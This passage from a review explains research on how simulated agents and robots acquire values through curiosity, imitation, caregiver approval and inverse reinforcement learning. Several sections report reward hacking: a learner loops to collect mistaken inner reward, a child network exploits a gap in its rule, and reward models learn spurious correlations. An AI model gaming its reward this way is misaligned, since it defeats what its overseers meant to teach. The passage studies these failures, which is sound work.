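An agent can also explore first and copy later. *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms* (2016) describes a robot that controlled a model of the human vocal tract and could either play with its own sounds or copy those of others. It began by exploring alone and switched to copying once it had enough skill to learn from what it heard. Both orders can arise when an agent chooses whatever brings the most progress, so these results don't support the idea that learners naturally start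 with imitation and grow out of it.

Copying can pass on faults too. Duminy and colleagues took the subgoals from 25,000 attempts by a robot using its right arm and gave them to a robot using its left. The first robot sometimes moved both objects when it needed to move only one, and the second picked up this habit. After 10,000 attempts of its own, the second robot still did this more often than a robot that had asked for help as it went along. The inherited record was still in its memory, so the result doesn't show that the habit would last without it.

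### When imitation is the reward

These robots imitate in order to learn. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) instead rewarded simulated agents for imitating and being imitated, even when they gained nothing else from it. They suspect that humans evolved a drive to understand others and be understood by them, and they wanted to know what reward could produce that drive.

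Two agents on a circle can each move left, move right or stay put at each step. An agent receives the same signal whether it meets its partner, a fixed object, or its partner's "shadow", a marker that follows the partner at a distance of a fifth of the circle. Both agents receive the signal when they meet each other, but if one meets the other's shadow, only that one receives it. An agent can therefore recognize its partner only by how the thing it has met behaves. Psychologists had already run this experiment with pairs of people, who spent most of their time in the experiment with each other.

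Fernando and colleagues first tried curiosity alone. Each agent predicted whether it would feel a signal at the next step. It received a reward of 0.1 for a correct prediction made with 90 per cent confidence. When a prediction was wrong, the reward rose with the agent's confidence. This rewards an agent for finding surprises where it had been confident in its predictions. Except for a brief period early on, the agents showed no preference for each other. An agent's predictions are never perfect, so it can find surprises in a fixed object as well as in a partner.

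If agents earn a reward simply for behaving alike, both can collect it by doing nothing. To avoid this, Fernando and colleagues had each agent compare the first five of its last ten steps with the second five. An agent earns a reward for imitating if it stands still while its partner touches it and moves away, then moves to create the same pattern of contact itself. It earns a reward for being imitated if it moves first and its partner then repeats the pattern while the agent stands still. An agent can't earn either reward from a fixed object, because the object does nothing while the agent waits.

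With these rewards, the agents met each other far more often than anything else, touching and parting in repetitive patterns. The researchers also tried a looser reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one event helps predict another. It rewarded an agent when its actions affected what its partner did next, and when its partner's actions affected its own. The agents again preferred each other, and their exchanges became more varied.

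This reward combines the two routes, since it is a form of intrinsic motivation that makes imitation rewarding. A child could copy her father because she enjoys copying him, and it would then be a mistake to ask whether she learned from her own motivation or from his example.

In a further experiment, one agent received a private signal telling it which half of the circle its partner should be in. It gained a point for every step its partner spent there and lost a point for every step in the other half. The partner could not see the signal and gained nothing from either half. It went to the correct half only when the agents received the social reward, because the first agent then learned to use their interaction as a reward. Cooperation suffered when the researchers rewarded agents only for influencing and not for being influenced, which suggests that a teacher can do more with a learner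 who finds being influenced rewarding.

The partner was rewarded for being with the other agent and had not adopted that agent's goal. It could not have continued alone, because the correct half changed between episodes and only the first agent knew which half was correct. Fernando and colleagues also expect that what the agents learned would not work with an unfamiliar partner.

### Giving curiosity a purpose

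A robot that follows its learning progress may learn a great deal that nobody needs. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, point out that this hardly shows in a laboratory, where there are few things to learn and the robot will probably learn the useful ones. A home offers an almost unlimited number. A curious robot there might search through someone's bag, break a fragile ornament or go into a room its owner has forbidden. They propose that people give the robot a purpose to direct its curiosity, and they distinguish three things:

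- *Purpose:* what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into separate containers.
- *Desire:* the robot's own representation of that purpose, which applies wherever the robot happens to be.
- *Goal:* what would satisfy the desire in a particular place. In one kitchen it might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, in another apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

Some of a robot's desires are needs, which the designer builds in, such as a charged battery or, for a curious robot, new knowledge. Others are missions, which the robot learns from its user. A mission's scores come from the user's purpose. If the user scores three pieces of fruit in the bowl as 1 and two pieces as 0.5, a robot that has understood her gives them the same scores. Each desire also has a priority. When children visit, the user can raise the priority of safety without changing what counts as safe.

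*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes a robot that focuses its exploration on objects relevant to a user's purpose. The user states the purpose aloud, the robot identifies the objects around it, and a language model determines which are relevant. If asked to sort fruit, for example, the robot would interact with the bananas and bowls but not the handbag.

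A mission is closer to being a new value than anything the curious robots acquired. In one of Baldassarre and colleagues' imagined scenarios, a new robot starts with a mission in which every situation scores zero, and its user fills in the scores, for instance by saying "well done". A weight therefore rises from zero within the robot's lifetime, but through instruction and feedback, so the robot needs neither curiosity nor a demonstrator to acquire it. Baldassarre and colleagues also acknowledge that the designer must build in some criterion that makes the robot take up its user's purposes, much as Batali and Grundy argued that every learner needs an innate standard to start from.

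It is also doubtful that a mission would count as the robot's own value. Its owner would want it to keep sorting fruit when she leaves the room, as a child who has internalized a rule would keep following it. But she would also want it to stop caring about fruit as soon as she changes her mind, which nobody expects of a child who has learned to be honest. The framework is a theoretical proposal, and Baldassarre and colleagues leave the wider problem of aligning AI with human values outside its scope.

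### What a test of values would need

The experiments with robots and simulated agents measured how accurately a learner reached its targets, which goals and teachers it chose, and whom it spent time with. These measures of skills, goals and social behaviour are at most indirect evidence about values. The robots that chose their own teachers also had a fixed value system, like the AIBO's, so they could not have developed a new value.

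An informative test would start with a learner whose value system can change and a demonstrator who shows a preference as well as a skill. Suppose the resident always washes delicate things by hand, although the dishwasher is quicker. The robot should first master both methods, so that neither offers further learning progress and it can't favour one merely because it is better at it. Then the resident moves out and takes her dishes with her. The robot continues to learn in another kitchen, where it finds a thin porcelain vase, which it has never seen her wash. Washing the vase by hand would take time that the robot could spend on something else it values.

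The researchers would also need two robots for comparison. One would have watched the resident use both methods equally often, which would teach it the same skills without the preference. The other would have explored the first kitchen alone and perhaps broken a few glasses. If only the robot that saw the preference washes the vase by hand, imitation is the likely source. If the lone explorer does so too, it may have come to care about fragile things on its own, or it may just have learned that broken glass interrupts its work. To distinguish these two explanations, the researchers could give it a vase that would crack only after the robot had finished and left.

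## A simulated learner whose caregiver leaves

The robot with the porcelain vase is an imaginary test of whether a value lasts after its source is gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ran a related test in simulation. A caregiver rewarded their learner for reaching a goal and later left for good, and the learner had no demonstrator to watch. They wanted to explain how people keep to standards they learned through other people's approval, whereas a program that learns from rewards normally drops a behaviour once the rewards stop.

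### Why an ordinary learner gives up

The learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid. One square is green and three contain blocks, and the program shuffles their positions for every episode of 20 steps. At each step, the learner can turn 90 degrees without penalty or move one square forward for a penalty of 0.045. The grid itself provides no reward. The caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 each time it reaches the green square, and the learner then starts again on a new grid.

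Suppose the green square is six forward moves away:

| | Caregiver present | Caregiver gone |
|---|---|---|
| Six forward moves | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Reaching the green square | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total for the trip | 0.13 | −0.27 |
| Total for staying put | 0 | 0 |

While the caregiver is present, even the longest direct route on an open grid, eight moves from corner to corner, brings a profit of 0.04. Once she has gone, every route makes a loss, and the learner does best by never moving forward. (These sums leave out a small discount on later rewards.)

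Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ran the simulation for 12,000 episodes. When the caregiver stayed throughout, the learner performed close to the best possible level by the end. When she left after 6,000 episodes, it soon stopped reaching the green square at all. It still knew the way when she left, but it kept learning, and every trip now taught it that moving was not worthwhile.

### A stand-in for the caregiver

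Their remedy is a second neural network, the internalized social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the rewards she gives and trains this network to predict them from the situation and the action. Most steps bring no reward, so Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced the training examples to include enough rewarded ones. When the caregiver leaves, the learner rewards itself with whatever the network predicts she would have given.

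The two learners try to maximize different sums:

ordinary learner: U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ

learner with the network: U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here *U* is the learner's utility at each step, *Rₑ* is the reward or penalty from the environment, *Rₛ* is the caregiver's reward, and *Rᵢ* is the network's prediction of *Rₛ*. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. If the network predicts 0.38 for the green square, the six-move trip yields a net utility of 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11 when the caregiver is absent. The trip is worthwhile whenever the prediction is above 0.27.

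After the caregiver left, the learner with the network kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Its inner reward doesn't fade because the network trains only on rewards from when the caregiver was present, so later events don't affect it. If the caregiver's absence counted as a reward of zero, the inner reward would fade, just as a child's liking for the rattle of a biscuit tin fades when she keeps finding the tin empty.

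### New grids and another player

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner next tested whether the inner reward would carry over to harder grids. They trained learners for 6,000 episodes with one block on the grid, then moved them to grids with five. They compared three agents:

- The *frozen* agent kept the policy it had learned with one block and learned nothing more.
- The *internalizing* agent kept learning for another 6,000 episodes, with only its own network to reward it.
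- The *oracle* kept learning with the caregiver's actual rewards.

They then counted how much reward the caregiver would have given each agent in 100 new episodes. The internalizing agent did significantly better than the frozen one and did not differ significantly from the oracle. With only ten runs of each agent, though, the comparison could easily have missed a small difference between the internalizing agent and the oracle. The researchers also tested the agents on a few layouts chosen by hand. The internalizing agent beat the frozen one on all but one layout, where all three agents did about as well as possible.

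The inner reward carries over better than the policy because judging the current step is easier than getting a whole sequence of moves right. An agent can use the reward to keep learning even where the moves it memorized no longer work. But the test changed only the obstacles and kept the goal a green square, so the reward network could succeed with one simple rule about what the goal looks like.

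In a further experiment, a boulder blocked a second player's only path to the green square. The learner could help by picking up the boulder and moving it, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the one with the network kept helping on grids it had not seen before. They compare its inner reward to the "warm glow" people feel when they do something for others.

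The task was hard even for trained learners. No result in the chart exceeds 0.37 goals per episode, and the chart averages only three runs. The learner had no concern for the other player before the caregiver began to reward it, unlike the toddlers who handed back pens without being thanked. Its inner reward depended on where the other player stood, so it would have kept clearing the path for a player who no longer wanted to go there.

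### Learning the wrong standard

An inner reward can last and still differ from the standard the caregiver meant to teach. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the original experiment with a network trained on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner collected more and more inner reward while reaching the green square less often. It sometimes walked in loops instead. For example, if the network wrongly predicts a reward of 0.4 for entering one ordinary square, and a loop of four forward moves through that square carries a penalty of 0.18, each lap yields a net reward of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the six-move trip.

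AI researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent collects a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The learner is like the boy who misunderstood his father's punishment and became devoted to vases.

More feedback makes such mistakes less likely. Each time the number of rewards doubled, the network's error on new examples fell about tenfold. If 10,000 rewards left an error of 0.001, for example, 20,000 would leave 0.0001 and 40,000 would leave 0.00001. The second doubling would take twice as many extra rewards as the first and remove a tenth as much error. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the drawbacks of a little more feedback would outweigh the benefits. The drawbacks include the caregiver's effort and the delay before the learner can do useful work.

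More feedback would not help if the caregiver rewarded the wrong thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver in the boulder task rewarded the learner as soon as it cleared the path, because its part was then over, the learner would come to value moving boulders for its own sake. They also note that people who teach with rewards usually give fewer of them once the pupil is succeeding. A child can take her mother's silence to mean that she no longer needs reminding, but the simulated learner would record a present caregiver and a reward of zero, and its network would learn that the green square no longer mattered.

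The model has this weakness because it treats approval as a number. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats approval and disapproval as messages about what is normal that also reach people who watch or hear about the event. A girl can learn not to push into a queue by hearing a shopkeeper scold a stranger. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner could learn only from rewards it received itself.

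Their caregiver also never made a mistake. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies what happens when a caregiver makes mistakes. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" towards people, and Balogh argues that a network must first learn to care, as a child does. In Balogh's simulation, people get thirsty and the water may be poisoned. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable, then leaves.

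In one experiment, Balogh gave the mother a rule that was too cautious in one place and incomplete in another. A child whose standard could not change afterwards inherited both faults. A child that kept correcting its standard based on what happened to the thirsty people repaired both. When the child's own reward could also influence its standard, it repaired the excessive caution, but in four of five runs it exploited the gap in the rule.

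Like the first of these children, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner has nothing to check its network against once the caregiver leaves. Balogh's second child could improve on its teacher, but only because Balogh had fixed in advance what counted as harm. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proposes that a learner whose evaluators may be biased use a few trusted signals, called axioms, to work out which evaluators are reliable.

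### When something else pays better

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the learner had no rewarding alternative to the green square, and only the penalty for walking counted against going there. If a red square at the same distance had given a reward of 0.6, the learner would have gone to it first.

Balogh works through this problem for his simulated child, which can either bring water to a thirsty person or work on its own task. Bringing water earns a reward of 3 in thanks. If neglecting the person carries a penalty of 10, the child still does better by neglecting them when the reward for its own task exceeds 13. If the penalty is 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,003, so a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty.

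Balogh's solution is a veto that rules out every action the child's learned standard scores as unacceptable. The child then picks the action it likes best from those left. If no action is acceptable, it chooses among the least bad. In one set of tests after further learning, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The guarantee holds only for the small worlds Balogh defined, and only if the child's later learning cannot remove the veto or corrupt the standard.

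An agent can hold a value even when something more important outweighs it. Someone who values punctuality but stops to help an injured cyclist still values punctuality. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner therefore doesn't need a veto to count as having internalized a value. A veto suits prohibitions, such as never giving anyone poisoned water, better than it suits ordinary preferences.

### Approval as a third route

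Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner finds its way to the green square by trial and error, and it learns from the caregiver's approval that the square is worth reaching. It has no curiosity and nobody shows it a route, so it fits neither the claim that values grow through an agent's own drives nor the claim that they grow through imitation. It still ends up with an inner drive that works when the learner is alone.

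*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes an earlier design that also turned other agents' judgments into an inner reward. Each agent learned to predict when its group would disapprove, and it earned extra reward for disapproving in the same situations. This inner reward was for enforcing the group's rules, while the agent followed the rules itself to avoid the others' disapproval.

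The psychological evidence that approval can teach is mixed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite Bandura and McDonald's experiment when they argue that rewards often come from other people, but praise alone had no significant effect in that experiment. A few approving words in one session are, however, much weaker than a reward at every success over thousands of episodes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that demonstrations, language and corrections could also train the inner reward, though the learner might need further machinery to interpret them. Imitation could then lead to the same result as approval.

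Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, tested what happens when a demonstrator leaves. Their learners searched a grid for rewards, with an expert to watch for the first ten episodes but not for the last ten. Learners that raised their estimate of any action they saw the expert take did equally well after the expert left. Others steered towards the expert. Among these, the ones with no internal map of the grid did worse after the expert left than similar learners that had never had one, while those that also built a map kept improving and eventually did best of all. The rewards stayed on the grid after the expert left, so every learner could still collect them. The learners kept their knowledge of where to find the rewards, but none had come to value anything new.

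Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner did change in that respect. At first, its reward depended only on the penalty for moving and the caregiver's approval. Later, the green square brought a reward even though nobody approved. The curious robots never changed in this way, but the learner's change, too, depended on a rule that programmers had written.

A sceptic could say that the learner still values only approval, and that its network just predicts what the absent caregiver would think. If she came back and started rewarding a red square instead, *P* would return to 1, the network's predictions would drop out of the sum, and the learner would follow her new wishes without having to choose between its own standard and hers. A grown woman who has internalized honesty, by contrast, would not start lying because her mother came to stay and praised a lie.

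The model also leaves out acceptance, the second of Grusec and Goodnow's steps. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner cares about social rewards from the start. It may misunderstand what the caregiver wants, but it cannot decide that she is being unfair.

### Reward models trained on human ratings

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner based their network partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers use to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators correspond to the caregiver, and the reward model corresponds to the learner's inner network. Both kinds of network can also fail in the same way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite Tien and colleagues,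 who found that reward models trained on paired judgments often pick up accidental correlations instead of what people cared about.

However, developers normally use the reward model only during training. The released language model has learned a policy from the reward model but doesn't include it or keep learning from it, so it is more like the frozen agent than the one that kept learning on the five-block grids. Success on the grids is not evidence that a language model has an inner reward of its own.

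Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, combined the two settings by training reward models on real caregivers' responses to children. They then used each reward model to further train small language models that had already learned from speech addressed to children. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a model's sentence was grammatical, for models first trained on 1 million or 10 million words.

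| What the reward model favoured | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances whose structure the caregiver reuses | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Utterances that do not make the caregiver ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Utterances that get a warm response | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Utterances that get a response on the same topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The models learned different things from different forms of real approval. Those that learned from warm responses produced longer but less grammatical utterances. One possible explanation for the last row is that caregivers often stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake, so the reward may have favoured mistakes. None of the rewards consistently improved the models' performance on tests that compare correct sentences with nearly identical incorrect ones. The models changed how they spoke, perhaps without learning any general rule of grammar.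 Grammar isn't a value, but a machine trying to learn kindness from a caregiver's smiles would face the same difficulty.

Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes a human drive he calls "Approval Reward", which resembles the simulated learner's. If another person's approval makes someone feel good, merely imagining that approval comes to feel good too, and eventually they take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. He contrasts this with the way rewards normally work in reinforcement learning. In a comment on the essay, he says he has strong concerns, but no proof, that such a drive would fail in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

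## AI agents that learned altruism from two groups of players

The AI agents in *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) learned from records of people who could sacrifice something to help another player. They received no approval, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner had a caregiver's approval but nobody to watch. The team, mostly from the University of Washington, included Barragan and Meltzoff, who had earlier studied infants giving away fruit. The team argues that cultures differ too much for engineers to write one moral code for every AI system, so a system should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. In the university's account of the study, Meltzoff says the values children learn this way are more "caught" than "taught".

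### Two unequal kitchens

The researchers simplified the video game *Overcooked*, in which players run a kitchen against the clock. In their version, two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns 10 points when the chef delivers it. The onions are close to the stove in the left half but much further away in the right half. The chef on the left can pass an onion to the other chef through a square between the halves, called the "cooperation bridge", but this takes time they could spend making more soup.

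The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three 60-second rounds, on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. The players did not know that the other chef was always a computer program. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. When it played on the left, it gave onions to a random half of the players and none to the others.

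In round 1, Latino players shared an average of about one onion for every four soups they delivered (0.24 per soup), and White players shared about one for every seven (0.14 per soup). The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in this round. Players who received help in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as they had in round 1, while the amount shared by those who received none hardly changed.

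### From visits to rewards

The AI agents learned from round 1 through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adapted it to neural networks.

The method has to deal with an ambiguity. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, infinitely many reward functions could account for the same behaviour. A player who gets 1 from cooking an onion and 0 from sharing it will make the same choices as one who gets 11 and 10. The method therefore looks for a pattern of behaviour that matches what people did and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is the measure of that randomness. The result is a rule that makes better-rewarded paths more likely without making them certain:

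probability of a path ∝ e^(total reward along the path)

This suits human players, who are inconsistent. If a player shares one onion in five, the method can estimate that the player values sharing somewhat but cooking more, instead of treating the gifts as mistakes.

Oliveira and colleagues' program repeats a cycle:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Train a policy to collect as much of that reward as it can.
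3. Work out how often this policy visits each state of the game, meaning each arrangement of chefs and onions.
4. Compare these visits with the visits in the human records.
5. Raise the reward for states that the humans visited more often than the policy did, lower it for states they visited less often, and go back to step 2.

The correction in the last step is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the fit:

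∂L/∂r = μ_D − 𝔼[μ_n]

Here *L* measures how well the reward function *r* fits the data, *μ_D* is how often the humans visited a state, and *𝔼[μ_n]* is how often the policy from cycle *n* visits that state on average.

Suppose a chef can take an onion only to the bridge or to the pot, and people choose the bridge 20 per cent of the time. Both rewards start at 0, so the policy chooses each place half the time. Its probability of choosing the bridge is 0.3 higher than people's, so the bridge's reward falls by 0.3 and the pot's rises by 0.3. The odds that the policy chooses the pot are now e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1.

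| Cycle | Reward for the bridge | Reward for the pot | Policy's visits to the bridge | Correction to the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 35% | −0.15 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 29% | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 25% | −0.05 |
| Eventually | −0.69 | 0.69 | 20% | 0 |

The corrections stop when the policy visits the bridge as often as people do.

The study's reward function was a small neural network rather than a table. It received 18 numbers describing each state, including the chef's position relative to the stove, whether an onion lay on the bridge, and whether the other chef was holding one. A correction for one state also changes the network's output for states with similar numbers, so the network can assign rewards in a kitchen it wasn't trained on.

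The researchers' choice of those 18 numbers limited what the network could learn. None of them recorded the other chef's calls for help or how far it had to walk. The network could learn to reward states in which the other chef had an onion, but it had no direct way to represent a duty to help someone who asks or who is in an unfair position.

The training data consisted of 2,958 traces. Each trace began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them, or 16 per cent, the player put the onion on the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the White players' traces and another on the Latino players'. For comparison, they trained a third on purely altruistic behaviour and a fourth on purely non-altruistic behaviour.

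### The same game in six new kitchens

To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing ÷ average reward per step when cooking

The researchers first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the four steps of a walk to the bridge earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.55, and the steps of a walk to the pot average 0.70. The sharing ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.79.

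The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino players, the agent trained on White players and the non-altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent had a ratio above 0, because the two walks share some rewarding features, such as holding an onion.

The researchers then moved the onions, the counters and the starting positions to make six new layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the agent trained on Latino players had a higher ratio than the agent trained on White players in every layout. Both agents had fairly high ratios where sharing was easy.

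So the learned rewards carried over to kitchens the players had never used, although the game and the 18 numbers stayed the same. But the sharing ratio measures generosity only indirectly. It compares the average reward per step, whereas a learning agent tries to maximize its total reward, so a ratio twice as high would not mean that an agent gave away twice as many onions.

### From onions to money

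In a further test, which did not involve cooking, one agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, each agent pays an expense of 1 unit with a probability of 0.8 or 2 units with a probability of 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other receives only 2. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

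Its reward at each step depends on three things:

reward = 1 if it has money + *w* if the other agent has money − 1 if its own balance falls to zero

The weight *w* came from the cooking game, where it was the reward for the other chef holding an onion. Each of the four agents had a different *w* and learned its own policy for the new game by trial and error.

The weight *w* determines how much risk an agent will take to give. Running out of money lowers its reward by 2, because it loses the 1 it gets for having money and receives the penalty of 1. Suppose a donation is certain to keep the other agent from running out for one step, but raises the giver's own chance of running out by *p*. The giver gains *w* and loses 2*p* on average, so donating raises its expected reward only if *p* is less than *w* ÷ 2.

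| Agent | Weight on the other having money (*w*) | Greatest added risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 0% |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | 4% |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% |

If giving adds a risk of 10 per cent, the average loss is 0.2. The agent trained on Latino players donates because it gains 0.27, which is more than the loss. The agent trained on White players would gain only 0.08, so it keeps its money.

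In the game itself, a donation does not always save the other agent. Suppose the giver has 3 units, the other agent has 1, and neither is about to be paid. If the giver keeps its money, it can't run out at this step, but the other agent will. If it donates, the other agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, but the giver has a 20 per cent chance of running out, which is an average loss of 0.4. The fully altruistic agent gains 0.8 on average, which is more than that loss, so it donates. The agent trained on Latino players would gain only 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22, which is less than the loss. These calculations cover only one step, whereas the trained agents also took into account whether their money would last until the next salary.

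The agent trained on Latino players donated more often than the one trained on White players, consistent with the weights. Both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the length of the game or changed the probabilities of the expenses.

Oliveira and colleagues decided by hand that another chef's onion corresponds to another agent's money, and that onions in one's own pot correspond to one's own savings. This matching is the crucial part of what they call a stronger form of generalization, and the agents did not do it themselves. Once the match is made, an agent with a weight of 0.27 will naturally tend to donate more than one with a weight of 0.08. The test therefore shows how generous each agent would be if its weight for onions also applied to money, but not that an agent can work out for itself that the two situations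 are alike.

It also doesn't show that the players themselves would behave this way, since none of them played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest asking people from both groups to play it, and say that if their choices differed from the AI's, the AI would be culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect a difference, they cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a new description can change how people play the same game, the players' willingness to share onions may be a poor guide to what they would do with money.

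It is also unclear what the weight of 0.27 measured. In the paper's description, each trace ended when the player put the onion down, before the other chef could pick it up. Any onion the other chef held during a trace must therefore have come from an earlier gift or from that chef's own store. The weight may partly reflect how often the other chef was holding an onion in each group's games, rather than how much the players wanted the other chef to have onions.

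### Differences between the groups

Players within each group varied widely. The two groups' averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation, or typical distance from the group's average, was 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. An agent that matched the average Latino player would therefore match many individual Latino players poorly.

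The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White players but 51.8 per cent of the Latino players, and men shared more than women in round 1. Oliveira and colleagues report that this gender effect was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Latino players still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and political views, so gender balance does not explain the whole difference.

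The AI agents, however, learned from the players' traces without any such correction. Suppose men in both groups shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women. The Latino group had about 26 more men per 100 players, which would raise its average by 0.026, or about a quarter of the gap between the groups. An agent trained on those players would learn the part of the gap due to gender along with the rest, and its reward function would not separate the effect of gender from that of culture.

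Players who shared also lost only points, not money, because everyone received $2 for taking part, however many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have widened the difference between the groups, and that paying people for each soup might change that difference. They also didn't ask players what they believed about the other chef or why they helped. Some may have cared that the other chef had a long walk, while others may have tried the bridge out of curiosity or thought they were supposed to use it.

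### Imitation or reciprocity?

The players who shared more after receiving help may have learned altruism by imitation, since they had watched another chef put onions on the bridge and then did the same. But they had also benefited from those onions, so they may have been returning a favour, or they may have learned how useful the bridge was. It is less likely that they shared more because playing on the right had taught them how hard that side was. The players who received no help had the same long walk, and they did not become more generous.

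Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, designed an online experiment to separate imitation from reciprocity. Some participants saw help without receiving it, which let the researchers distinguish people who copy generosity they have only observed from people who pass on generosity they have received. In the University of Notre Dame's *The Science of "Paying it Forward"*, they report that among more than 600 participants, both receiving and observing help made people more likely to be generous to a stranger. But people who observed a great deal of generosity became less willing to help, apparently because they felt their help wasn't needed.

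Both explanations are therefore plausible for the cooking game. Adding a group of players who watched one chef help another but received no onions themselves would help distinguish between the explanations. If imitation were enough, these players should also share more in round 3. The decline that Tsvetkova and Macy found suggests that people don't just copy what they see. Someone who watches a crowd of helpers and decides that her own help is unnecessary may care about the person in need as much as before.

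The increase appeared in the next round, which was the last. The experiment did not test whether the players had come to value helping more or were still responding to what had just happened. The increase did not affect the AI agents, because they learned only from round 1.

### Inferring rewards instead of copying actions

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural cloning could also have produced an agent that shared as much as the average member of each group. They prefer to infer rewards because a reward function can still guide an agent when the right actions change, as it did on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's harder grids. People can also inspect a reward function that uses understandable features and see which of two agents gives more weight to the other chef's onion.

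Evidence from simulated chefs supports the argument about new situations. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe each agent's reward in a pair as:

reward = own reward + λ × partner's reward

An agent with a λ of 0 ignores its partner's results, one with a λ of 1 weighs them equally with its own, and one with a negative λ favors outcomes that are bad for its partner. The weights of 0.08 and 0.27 in the donation game measure roughly the same thing.

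Villin and Dimitrakakis recorded three simulated chefs, working two at a time, who were all selfish or slightly hostile (λ between −0.25 and 0). A learner inferred each chef's rewards from its work. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner, set its λ to various levels, and measured how well the remaining chef did compared with having a partner that knew the true rewards. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the inferred rewards gave an error of 0.025 and behavioural cloning gave 0.548. A cloned partner can only repeat the unhelpful behaviour in the records, while a partner that knows what the other chef wants can help, even if it learned only from unhelpful chefs.

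This success depended on seeing the chefs with different partners. When the learner saw only one pair, its error rose to 0.330. A chef who leaves the pot free might be considerate or might just dislike cooking, and the learner has to see that chef with another partner to tell which. With another inference method that also used a single pair, raising the AI partner's λ did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse.

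In round 1 of Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, all players had the same programmed partner. Adding a second partner who had plenty of onions and never called for help would have shown whether players used the bridge only when someone needed it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the agents learned concern for another chef or a preference for using the bridge. This is an example of the wider difficulty of inferring values from behaviour.

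### Giving an agent the inferred values

Oliveira and colleagues used each inferred reward function as the agent's own, so the agent adopted the inferred values automatically. It had no earlier values to weigh against them, so, like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, it could not reject them.

The set-up is also why the weights lasted. Each agent learned its donation policy over 100,000 practice games with no human players to watch. The learning method changed only the policy, so *w* stayed the same throughout.

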